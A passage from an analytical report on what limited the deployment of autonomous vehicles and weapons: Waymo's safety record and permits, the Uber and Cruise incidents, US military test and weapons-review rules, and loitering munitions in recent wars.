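| Spring 2026 | About 10 | 500,000 (March) | 220 million (March) |
| Later in 2026 | 14 (September) | Over 500,000 (November) | 271 million (June) |

The ride figures for 2023 and 2025 come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the March 2026 mileage from Waymo's *From the road* (2026), and the September city count from Holt's *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* (2026). The fleet grew from about 1,500 vehicles in May 2025 to at least 3,800 in September 2026, according to Bloomberg figures in The Last Driver License Holder's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026). Waymo has also kept growing within existing cities, and in October 2026 it was adding nearly 250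 square miles across five areas within a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares the crashes in its 271.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas. It takes the data on its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, and the data on human crashes from police records. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where Waymo's cars drive most.

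| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Even if Waymo's expected number were almost nine, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, the reduction would still be about 85%. The injury figure includes a correction for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

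The benefit varies a lot by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with Waymo's 15, and 169 rear-end injury crashes, compared with Waymo's 88. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, though the comparison does not separate out those in which the Waymo car was hit from behind.

Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objections that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped and that the data contain few catastrophic crashes. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately, although it had driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's failure-free test requires. The comparison also combines all versions of the software, includes no significant snowfall and does not adjust for the time of day. Waymo's researchers did much of the work, but independent reviewers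 checked it for scientific journals and anyone can download the data.

The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. An insurance study over 25.3 million miles partly corrected for this by comparing Waymo with the newest human-driven cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims. Nobody has good enough mileage data to make the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers or professional ones.

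*Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports that Waymo already had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its first 7.1 million miles. By late 2023, when the service was still small, its cars were probably much safer than the average driver on the streets where they ran. But Waymo had chosen those streets because it judged the cars ready for them, so the record does not show how the cars would have done in the places and conditions that Waymo was still avoiding.

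### Arizona, Texas and California

In 2015 Arizona's governor told state agencies to support self-driving tests. From 2018 the state asked companies to declare that a driverless car would obey traffic laws and could bring itself to a safe stop. A 2017 Texas law allowed driverless cars that were insured, recorded data and could obey traffic laws, and it stopped cities from adding their own rules. Neither state examined the evidence that a car could drive safely. In 2025 Texas passed a law requiring state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles from 2026, but the state still relies largely on companies' own statements.

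In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a driverless car may use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge passengers for rides.

| | Arizona | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's paid driverless service opens to the public | October 2020 | March 2025 | August 2023 |
| Waymo vehicles, September 2026 | Over 500 | Over 450 | Over 2,100 |
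| Driverless miles by June 2026 | 92 million | 21 million (Austin only) | 150 million |

Service began almost three years earlier in Arizona than in California. Permits could explain the difference, but so could driving conditions, since Phoenix has wide roads, little rain and few pedestrians, whereas San Francisco is hilly and crowded. Service began last in Texas, even though the state required little. In October 2015 Google sent a blind man through Austin in a car with no driver. State permits cannot explain why Waymo then took more than nine years to open a public service there.

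More than half of Waymo's fleet is now in California, which has the strictest rules of the three states. The demand for paid rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles seems to have outweighed the cost of the permits. The rules may still have kept out smaller companies that could not afford the paperwork.

### Time spent waiting for permission

California did delay Waymo at the start. The state had no procedure for testing cars without a driver until April 2018, when Waymo was already testing them in Phoenix. In its application, Waymo cited 5 million miles on public roads and its driverless cars in Arizona. California issued the permit in October 2018, so it delayed testing by at most about a year.

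Later approvals came faster, and Waymo did not always use them immediately. In January 2024, Waymo sent the Public Utilities Commission an updated passenger safety plan and cited its study of crashes over 7.1 million miles (Waymo, 2024). Six weeks later, the commission approved an expansion that included freeways. Waymo did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025, a 20-month delay that resulted from the company's own decisions.

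A later expansion took longer. A filing by Waymo shows that the Department of Motor Vehicles approved a much larger area on 21 November 2025. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the Public Utilities Commission approved an expansion across 18 counties in mid-August 2026. The second approval came almost nine months after the first, and both probably concerned the same area. Some of that time may have passed before Waymo filed its request with the commission.

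But even this wait may have delayed the San Diego launch only slightly. In early July Waymo was still preparing to remove the specialists from its cars in San Diego, Tampa and Denver, and it opened its service to the public in all three cities on 1 September. Florida requires no comparable permit, so Tampa should have opened first if the commission had been holding San Diego back. But Waymo may have timed its preparations in San Diego to match the decision it expected.

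Stronger evidence of slow approval comes from places and vehicles that existing law did not cover. Waymo announced in March 2025 that it would carry passengers in Washington, DC, in 2026, although the city did not yet allow cars without a person ready to take over. The service was not open there in September 2026. General Motors asked NHTSA in February 2022 to exempt the Origin, a Cruise van with no steering wheel, from equipment standards written for human drivers. GM still had no exemption when it abandoned the van in July 2024.

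### Uber and Cruise

In other cases the problem was a faulty system. In March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, with a person behind the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking to prevent false alarms.

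Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days later. The company resumed limited tests in Pittsburgh in December 2018, then sold its self-driving business to Aurora two years later. Stricter proof requirements might have kept the car off the road until engineers had fixed these faults.

Cruise had passed the formal tests. California gave it the state's first permit to charge for driverless rides in June 2022, and in August 2023 allowed it to charge across San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but its software had not detected that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

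The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere, and later resumed supervised driving in Arizona and Texas. In December 2024, General Motors ended its funding for robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension had damaged the business, but Cruise could still have worked towards a driverless service in other states.

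### Tesla and Aurora

Tesla sold driver assistance under human supervision, so it did not have to prove that its cars could drive alone. In 2016 it said that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving, and from 2020 it gave selected customers software that could steer through city streets while they watched the road. Tesla gained a huge amount of data this way, but only about supervised driving.

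Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car, and a few cars began to run without one in January 2026. Texas did not require the employee, so Tesla kept one by choice. By the end of 2025 Tesla had not applied for a driverless permit in California. Its progress was therefore slow either because its software was not good enough or because Tesla did not have enough proof to satisfy itself that it was.

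Aurora's trucks are a clearer case of a developer waiting for proof of safety. The company built a formal safety case for a route between Dallas and Houston, where Texas law already allowed it to operate. In October 2024 it postponed its launch from the end of that year to April 2025 to finish validating the system. Its first commercial driverless trips began that spring, but within weeks Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat. PACCAR, which made the trucks, had asked for one because they contained prototype parts. Aurora said it did not need the observer for safety, and Texas did not require one.

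Autonomous trucks also face growing public opposition. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, reports public wariness and even litigation as trucks move from testing to deployment. But the federal government is laying out a clearer path from limited deployments to wider use, according to *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

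### Other possible causes

Rare situations have continued to cause problems for cars already in service. After the San Francisco blackout and the school bus incidents, Waymo halted freeway rides for more than two months in 2026. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that federal officials also pressed developers to stop their cars from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances. These problems seem more like shortcomings in the cars' performance than a lack of evidence that the cars are safe.

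Money also matters, because a robotaxi company has to buy cars and sensors, map each city and build depots before it earns many fares. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in early 2026, while Ford and General Motors gave up. According to *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026), Waymo is counting on a cheaper van, the Ojai, but had only about 300 in service in August 2026. A new model also adds assurance work. Waymo's Hyundai cars had to start again in July with specialists on board, despite the company's years of driverless experience.

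The threat of liability affects release decisions partly by giving companies reason to demand more evidence of safety than the law requires. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 death involving its driver-assistance system. Public anger has a similar effect, since a company that hurts someone may lose its permit and its investors. Both incentives would remain if permits were no longer required.

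Demand may have become a limit in California by 2026. Hubbard reports that Waymo drove 18% more miles there in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. Almost 48% of its miles had no passenger on board. Hubbard suggests the fleet may have grown faster than demand, but also that Waymo may have been preparing new areas or recovering from the freeway pause. But rides reached a record of about 357,000 a week in September, so any shortage of customers may have been temporary.

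### Which constraint mattered when

Until about 2020, the main limit on deployment was probably what the cars could do. Uber's software could not handle a person crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Waymo kept a specialist in the car on at least 90% of its rides in one state, even though that state would have let it run every ride without one. However, it may have done so partly because it could not yet rule out faults.

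From about 2020 to 2025, the lack of proof that the cars were safe probably mattered more, at least for Waymo and Aurora. Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers almost from the start of large-scale service, yet the company added cities and freeways slowly. A 2017 RAND study that Waymo cites found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. By that standard, Waymo may have waited too long. But the study's conclusion depends on the public still accepting the cars after they hurt people, and Cruise lost its permit within three months of its largest approval.

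The companies' forecasts were wrong by years, and state permits mostly added only months to the delay. By 2026 Waymo could enter several cities at once, and its expansion depended more on vehicles, customers and the law in places such as Washington. It still applied its own release tests to each new city, road type and vehicle.

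## Military testing and weapons review: United States programmes

The Pentagon sets the requirements for its autonomous systems, pays for them, tests them and decides when troops may use them. It can therefore relax a demand for proof much more easily than a robotaxi company can change California's permit rules. In 2012 the Defense Science Board found that the services had already sent drones to war without finishing operational tests. A written requirement is thus weak evidence of delay, and its enforcement has to be checked programme by programme.

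### The approvals a new system needs

| Step | Main question | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental test | Does the system meet its specification? | The service's test centres and the programme office |
| Airworthiness approval | Is the aircraft safe to fly within stated limits? | Engineers in the service that operates it |
| Operational test | Does the system work in realistic combat conditions with ordinary troops? | The service's independent test agency |
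| Senior review, for some autonomous weapons | Will people keep enough control over the use of force, and are failures unlikely enough? | Three senior officials, at two separate points |

The Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024) equates developmental testing with verification and operational testing with validation. Suppose a drone must find a truck five kilometres away. Developmental testers check whether it can do this on a range. Operational testers give the drone to an ordinary crew, hide the truck under a net and jam the radio. A drone that passed on the range may well fail under these conditions.

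Military aircraft do not need a certificate from the FAA, because each service approves its own. A service can limit an approval to a few flights over a test range, so an experimental aircraft can fly long before anyone has shown that it is fit for squadron service.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the services' operational tests. The office approves the test plans for important programmes and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. In 2023 about 270 programmes were on the list it kept jointly with the officials who oversee developmental testing. The largest programmes generally cannot start full-rate production until the office has reported.

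### The senior review of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, adds the senior review. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" once somebody has activated it. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets a person has chosen, such as a particular group of tanks. An order to attack any tank of a certain model would not be specific enough.

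The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the weapon needs a second approval, from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman. The officials examine the design and test plans in the first review and the test results in the second. They also check that the weapon will break off an attack or ask for instructions if it cannot finish within the intended time and area, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly after a fault.

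The directive requires "sufficient confidence" and a risk of unintended attacks that is acceptable given the mission, but it sets no maximum failure rate. Officials can therefore accept more risk when a mission is urgent, but developers cannot work out in advance how many successful trials will be enough. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review, which could burden developers who update their software often.

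Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks, by firing at objects such as missiles
- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles by firing at equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers

The directive also leaves out cyber weapons, mines and unarmed vehicles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

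The 2023 revision added the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be described as defending the drone. The revision also let a base's automatic defences be supervised remotely over a network. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the new text made approval easier, because managers could now see what they had to do.

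In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, so the review did not directly delay any weapon in its first six years. An official said in August 2023 that the department had started the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), but the Pentagon would not discuss particular weapons. It has published no count of reviews since.

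The review may still have discouraged some designs. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense that under the 2012 version it was not clear whom to ask or how to begin. A cautious manager could have avoided the review by having a person choose each target. That decision would have reduced the weapon's autonomy but would not appear in a count of applications.

### The order to rewrite the directive

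Congress now requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Under the defence act for 2026, the Pentagon must also tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and give its reasons, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws. Many waivers would suggest that the review would otherwise have delayed weapons that commanders wanted.

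In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the military's adoption of AI. But it kept the requirement for rigorous testing and ordered officials to write standard test methods within 120 days and plan a test range for AI. The White House thus treated the lack of standard test methods as a problem, as well as the bureaucracy.

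Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hurried rewrite of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might provoke such accidents so that the United States would lose its foreign bases (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who led the policy's 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

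A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human had always been in the loop when the military used autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require a human in the loop, only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Congressional Research Service says need not include manual control of the weapon. A Senate committee approved rules that would put some of the testing requirements into law (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Today).

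### Four programmes with very different timetables

| Programme | Starting point | Later milestone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ground-collision avoidance | Technology developed in the 1980s | In service on F-16s in September 2014 | About 30 years |
| X-47B | Landed on an aircraft carrier in July 2013 | Navy ordered a different carrier drone in August 2018 | 5 years |
| X-62A | First flights by machine-learned pilots in December 2022 | Mock dogfight with a crewed F-16 in September 2023 | 9 months |
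| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Air Force chose two builders in April 2024 | First flights in August and October 2025 | 16 and 18 months |

The milestones differ, so the intervals are not a ranking. Only the first ends with a system in everyday use.

The senior review cannot explain the pace of the first three programmes. Ground-collision avoidance is not a weapon, the X-47B was unarmed, and the X-62A is a research aircraft that nobody planned to field. Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive does not cover early research, which at the time still included Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The Air Force has since said that people will decide when these aircraft use their weapons, which would probably make them semi-autonomous and exempt from the review.

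### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Air Combat Command dates the technology behind Auto GCAS, the F-16's run-time monitor, to the 1980s, but pilots did not want software that might take control while they were deliberately flying low. Engineers therefore gave the system three priorities in a fixed order: do no harm, avoid interfering with the pilot, and prevent a crash. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the final version, unlike earlier systems, waits to act until the calculated time to impact is very short.

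The Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA made 103 test flights with an F-16, then handed the work to the fighter programme offices in 2010. Flight tests of the production design began in autumn 2011. Edwards Air Force Base reported that engineers had adjusted the predicted flight path, the automatic recovery and the altitude margin, partly to reduce unnecessary activations. The first F-16s received the full system in September 2014, so this last round of testing took about three of the roughly thirty years.

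Earlier F-16s had to wait longer for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) because many had analogue flight computers that could not run the software. The F-22 office chose a different system. The F-35 office planned to fit Auto GCAS in about 2024, but the aircraft received it in 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The system had been saving F-16 pilots for years by then, so the original date probably reflected the F-35's crowded upgrade schedule more than any lack of evidence that the system worked.

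The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots since September 2014, or at least one a year on average. At that rate, the four-year delay between handover and first use could have led to about four deaths. But part of that time went into reducing false alarms, and pilots might have switched off a system that kept interrupting them.

### The X-47B and the aircraft that replaced it

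The X-47B was a tailless jet that Northrop Grumman built to show the Navy that a drone could operate from a carrier. It first flew in February 2011 and made two arrested landings on the USS *George H.W. Bush* on 10 July 2013. On a third approach it detected a fault in a navigation computer, abandoned the landing and flew to an airfield ashore, as it was designed to do. In April 2015 it refuelled from a tanker in flight, and the Navy then retired it.

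The planned successor, UCLASS, was supposed to enter service around 2020. The Navy wanted a surveillance aircraft that could fly for many hours and carry out light strikes. Several members of Congress and some defence officials wanted a stealthy bomber that could fly deep into defended territory. The two aircraft need different wings, engines and budgets, so the Navy repeatedly postponed its request for designs while the argument continued.

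In February 2016 the Pentagon redirected the project to build a tanker drone. Navy fighters were using perhaps a fifth to a third of their flights to refuel other fighters, which the drone could do instead. In August 2018 Boeing won the contract for the aircraft, now called the MQ-25. The Navy first expected it to enter service in 2024, then moved the date to fiscal year 2027 after manufacturing delays.

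The documented reasons for the slow pace are therefore a change of purpose and, later, production problems. Better verification methods would not have helped the Navy decide whether it needed a scout, a bomber or a tanker. Critics suspected that naval aviators were also protecting strike missions for crewed aircraft. Doubts about the autonomy may have made a tanker more attractive, because a tanker does not choose targets, but the X-47B had already completed the carrier landings that many considered the hardest part.

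### Machine-learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. Engineers in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test neural-network pilots trained for air combat in simulation. The team could not verify the networks in advance, so it relied on the aircraft's built-in protections, which work like a run-time monitor.

The experimental software sends its commands through a separate computer that compares the aircraft's motion with set limits. If the aircraft exceeds a limit, the software disconnects and a safety pilot takes over with the normal F-16 controls. The pilot can also disconnect it at any time. This separate backup let engineers retrain the network between flights, and they tried new versions in simulation before loading them.

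Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In the later flights, the X-62A fought mock dogfights with a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. According to DARPA, the safety pilots did not need to disconnect the software during the dogfights.

Even if the pilots had not had to intervene on any of the 21 flights, the formula for failure-free tests would only rule out an intervention rate above about one flight in seven. The true uncertainty is greater because the software kept changing. Engineers had found a quick way to approve experiments on one aircraft with expert pilots aboard, but had not shown that the software could fly safely without them. This lack of proof probably did limit what the military could do next, though nobody was trying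 to put the X-62A into service.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters, carrying sensors or missiles. The Air Force has used a planning figure of about 1,000 aircraft. In April 2024 it chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first versions. It bought the mission software separately from the aircraft, an approach the Defense Science Board had recommended in 2012.

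General Atomics' aircraft first flew on 27 August 2025 and Anduril's on 31 October. Anduril chose to make even its first flight semi-autonomous, without a person steering by remote control, and said that finishing the software took more time. It could have flown sooner with a remote pilot, but the short delay gave it earlier evidence about the software.

The Air Force planned to decide on production in fiscal year 2026, about two years after it chose the builders. It also formed an experimental unit in Nevada to work out how pilots should use the aircraft before the final design was settled, which gives operators evidence earlier than the traditional sequence does. So far the timetable seems to have depended mainly on how long the aircraft and software took to build and on the Air Force's willingness to pay for both, though the hardest operational tests were still to come when the aircraft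 first flew.

### Replicator's missed target

Replicator was the Pentagon's attempt to avoid such long timetables. In August 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks promised several thousand cheap uncrewed land, sea and air systems within two years. They were to be "attritable", meaning that commanders could accept losing them, so assurance requirements should have been a smaller obstacle than they were for an expensive jet.

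By August 2025 the Replicator programme had delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September that some of the chosen systems were unreliable, while others cost too much or took too long to make in the necessary numbers. The Pentagon had also struggled to find software that could coordinate large numbers of drones from different companies. Three months after the programme began, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) had described great technological and staffing challenges.

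An unreliable drone is a case of failed tests, and a shortage of factory capacity is a production problem. The software for large groups of drones is harder to classify. Capability seems the likelier limit, because the reports describe software that did not coordinate the drones well enough, but engineers may have had working programs that they could not test at full scale.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over from Replicator in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. CSIS thought buying drones was the easy part. It said the United States had enough money, talent and industrial capacity, and blamed slow progress on grand top-down designs and separate software in each service.

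### The 2025 cuts to the operational test office

On 28 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The office had 94 staff, plus contractors, and was left with 46 staff. Its resources fell by 80%, according to *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025). Hegseth said in the order that some of the office's work was redundant and affected the Pentagon's ability to field the best systems quickly.

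If oversight of operational tests had been the binding constraint, fielding should have sped up after the cut. The early evidence does not show this. Replicator missed its deadline three months later, although that was too soon for the cut to have helped much. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) described it as a response to a purchasing system that was not keeping pace with technology. The command is due to be partly operational by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

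Hegseth was still trying to shorten approvals in November 2026. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a memo aimed at the Pentagon's lengthy processes for buying and fielding weapons that destroy drones. That these processes were still lengthy suggests the test office was not the main cause of delay.

But eighteen months is a short time to judge by. The office mattered most near the end of a programme, and a system in early development in 2025 would not reach that point until years later. The services also kept their own test agencies. Other changes happened at the same time, including much larger budget requests and a July 2025 order that let more commanders buy small drones themselves. If fielding speeds up by 2028, it will be difficult to tell which change was responsible.

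A better comparison would measure how long similar programmes waited between the end of development and first use, before and after the cut. It would also need an independent record of failures in service, because with fewer people looking for faults, the office will probably report fewer whether or not the systems have improved.

### Testers and their critics

Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin, the last two directors of the test office before the cuts, argue that the Pentagon is fielding systems without knowing their limits. They give the example of a drone that cannot connect to a particular network in certain conditions. If testers miss the fault, a whole group of sensors and weapons could fail in battle. They accept that automated tests and simulation can help, but think it is reckless to remove experienced testers before reliable tools exist to replace them.

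Schmidt and Guertin also argue that less testing can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system without knowing how it fails. This fits the Defense Science Board's 2016 prediction about trust and the work to make Auto GCAS acceptable to pilots. But they do not name a system that commanders refused to use after the cuts, and as former directors of the office, they have reason to value it highly.

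Critics who blame testing for delays have a stronger case when they object to its timing. The Defense Science Board explained in 2024 that a service may set its requirements years before the operational test. Suppose the Navy designs a drone in 2016 to resist that year's jammers. By 2024 an enemy has better jammers, and the drone fails an operational test even though it meets every requirement. The programme's managers may blame the testers for the delay, even though the drone would have failed in war.

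The Board renewed its 2016 call to test systems throughout their lives. It also found that poor record-keeping causes delays. Researchers often do not hand over their data and models in a usable form, so a new programme has to collect existing knowledge again for its risk assessment. Better records would save this time without lowering the standard of proof. In fiscal year 2022, only 7% of the programmes under the test office's oversight were developing a digital twin, a virtual copy of a system that engineers can test repeatedly.

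Some safety rules for testing also seem out of date. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by CNAS, another Washington research institute, recommended adapting them to uncrewed systems, since a crash may destroy an expensive machine without endangering a pilot. The Defense Science Board had made a related complaint about test ranges in 2012. The rules may therefore have slowed the collection of evidence for more than a decade, although it is unclear how much they delayed any particular programme.

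Developers do not always wait for the evidence that official policy asks for. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 review by Congress's auditors of projects that included weapons with target recognition. Officials told the auditors that their projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. Projects that depart from the guidelines avoid some of the delay but leave commanders with less evidence about what the weapons will do.

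## Fielding in wartime: loitering munitions

Most of the American programmes had years to finish their tests. An army under attack has less time and can accept losing cheap weapons that fail. If a demand for proof was keeping autonomous weapons out of use, they should have spread fastest in wars, where that demand is weakest. Loitering munitions did spread quickly after 2020, but a person still chose the target in most cases.

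### What the machine does and what the person does

A loitering munition has to reach an area, search it, recognise a target and fly into it, and at some point somebody has to decide whether to attack. Engineers can automate these functions separately.

| Function | Harpy (Israel) | Harop (Israel) | Shahed-type drone (Iran, Russia) | Small Ukrainian drone with a guidance module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
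| Navigation | Automatic | Automatic, but the operator can redirect it | Automatic, along a preset route | Pilot |
| Search | Automatic, for radar signals | Operator, through a camera | None | Pilot |
| Target recognition | Automatic, by radio frequency | Operator | None | Pilot, sometimes with help from software |
| Decision to attack | Made before launch, for any matching radar in the area | Operator | Made before launch, for a fixed place | Pilot |
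| Final approach | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic once the pilot has marked the target |

A Shahed-type drone does not look for anything, so strictly it is not a loitering munition, although analysts often count it as one.

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) found that manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as keeping a person in the loop. The operator watches a video feed, authorises the strike and can call it off. The maker of the Israeli SkyStriker says operators can abort until two seconds before impact. But a company official described selecting a target as "really just dragging an icon on the screen", so a person can formally make the decision while giving it very little thought. The *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) covers 24 types and reports references to AI for only two, the Russian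 Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2.

### The Harpy and the claim about verification

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars. Before launch, its crew chooses an area and a set of radio frequencies. The Harpy flies there, circles for up to nine hours and dives on any radar that matches. If the radar switches off, the weapon can break off its attack and resume circling. Nobody has to approve the particular radar it hits. China, India, South Korea and Turkey all bought versions, although Bode and Watts say it is unclear whether anyone has fielded the Harpy in its fully automatic mode.

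The Harpy can choose and attack a target in open surroundings without supervision, and it was on sale years before Dahm argued that authorities could not certify such systems without new verification methods. So the lack of these methods did not keep every such weapon off the market. The United States also automated weapons early. CNAS (2021) traces computer-controlled air defence to the 1950s and notes that American forces later deployed weapons that automated every step of an engagement.

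However, the Harpy's task is unusually easy to specify. CEPA, a research institute in Washington, argues that its behaviour is predictable because a person sets the area and the frequency range, and the weapon cannot learn or change these rules. Testers can switch radars on and off on a range and see which ones it attacks. A weapon that finds tanks by camera must tell a tank from a tractor at any angle, in fog and under netting, so it comes much closer to Dahm's problem of too many situations to test. Even with the Harpy, testers can check only that it finds the right radar, not who will be near that radar during a war.

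The next Israeli design, the Harop, gave a person more control. Israel Aerospace Industries began work on it in the late 1990s and showed it in 2009. Its camera lets it attack many targets that emit no radar signal, and an operator selects them. The operator's role fits Dahm's view that nobody could verify a machine making such choices, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the image-recognition software of the time was not good enough.

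### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2016 and 2020

The first suspected use of a loitering munition in combat came in April 2016, when Azerbaijan flew a Harop over Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory it disputed with Armenia. An Armenian spokesman said the Harop hit a bus and killed seven military volunteers.

By the 2020 war, Azerbaijan had an estimated 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers. It seems to have used loitering munitions mainly against radars and missile launchers at first, and later against artillery, armour, supply lines and groups of soldiers. It also reportedly flew old Antonov-2 biplanes by remote control as bait. When Armenian air defences switched on their radars to track the biplanes, Harops attacked the radars.

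If the inventory figures are roughly right, Azerbaijan had only about 230 loitering munitions, and each could strike once. About 4,000 Armenian soldiers died, so these weapons can hardly have caused most of the deaths. Destroying air defences would have helped Azerbaijan's other weapons, though, and many commentators credited its drones for its victory. The makers describe all three types as having a person in the loop, but some may be able to attack without one, and Bode and Watts could not establish how Azerbaijan's crews used them.

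### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) gave the best-known account of an autonomous attack. In 2020 forces allied with Libya's Government of National Accord pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. According to the panel, the pursuing forces used drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive. The panel wrote that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

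The panel did not describe a particular attack made without a link. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel also did not say for certain that such a weapon had killed anyone. Press reports added to the confusion. An article in The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, stated that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from these weapons, but the panel used that phrase about the forces' Pantsir air-defence systems. The same offensive also involved guns and rockets, which makes it harder to attribute losses to any one weapon.

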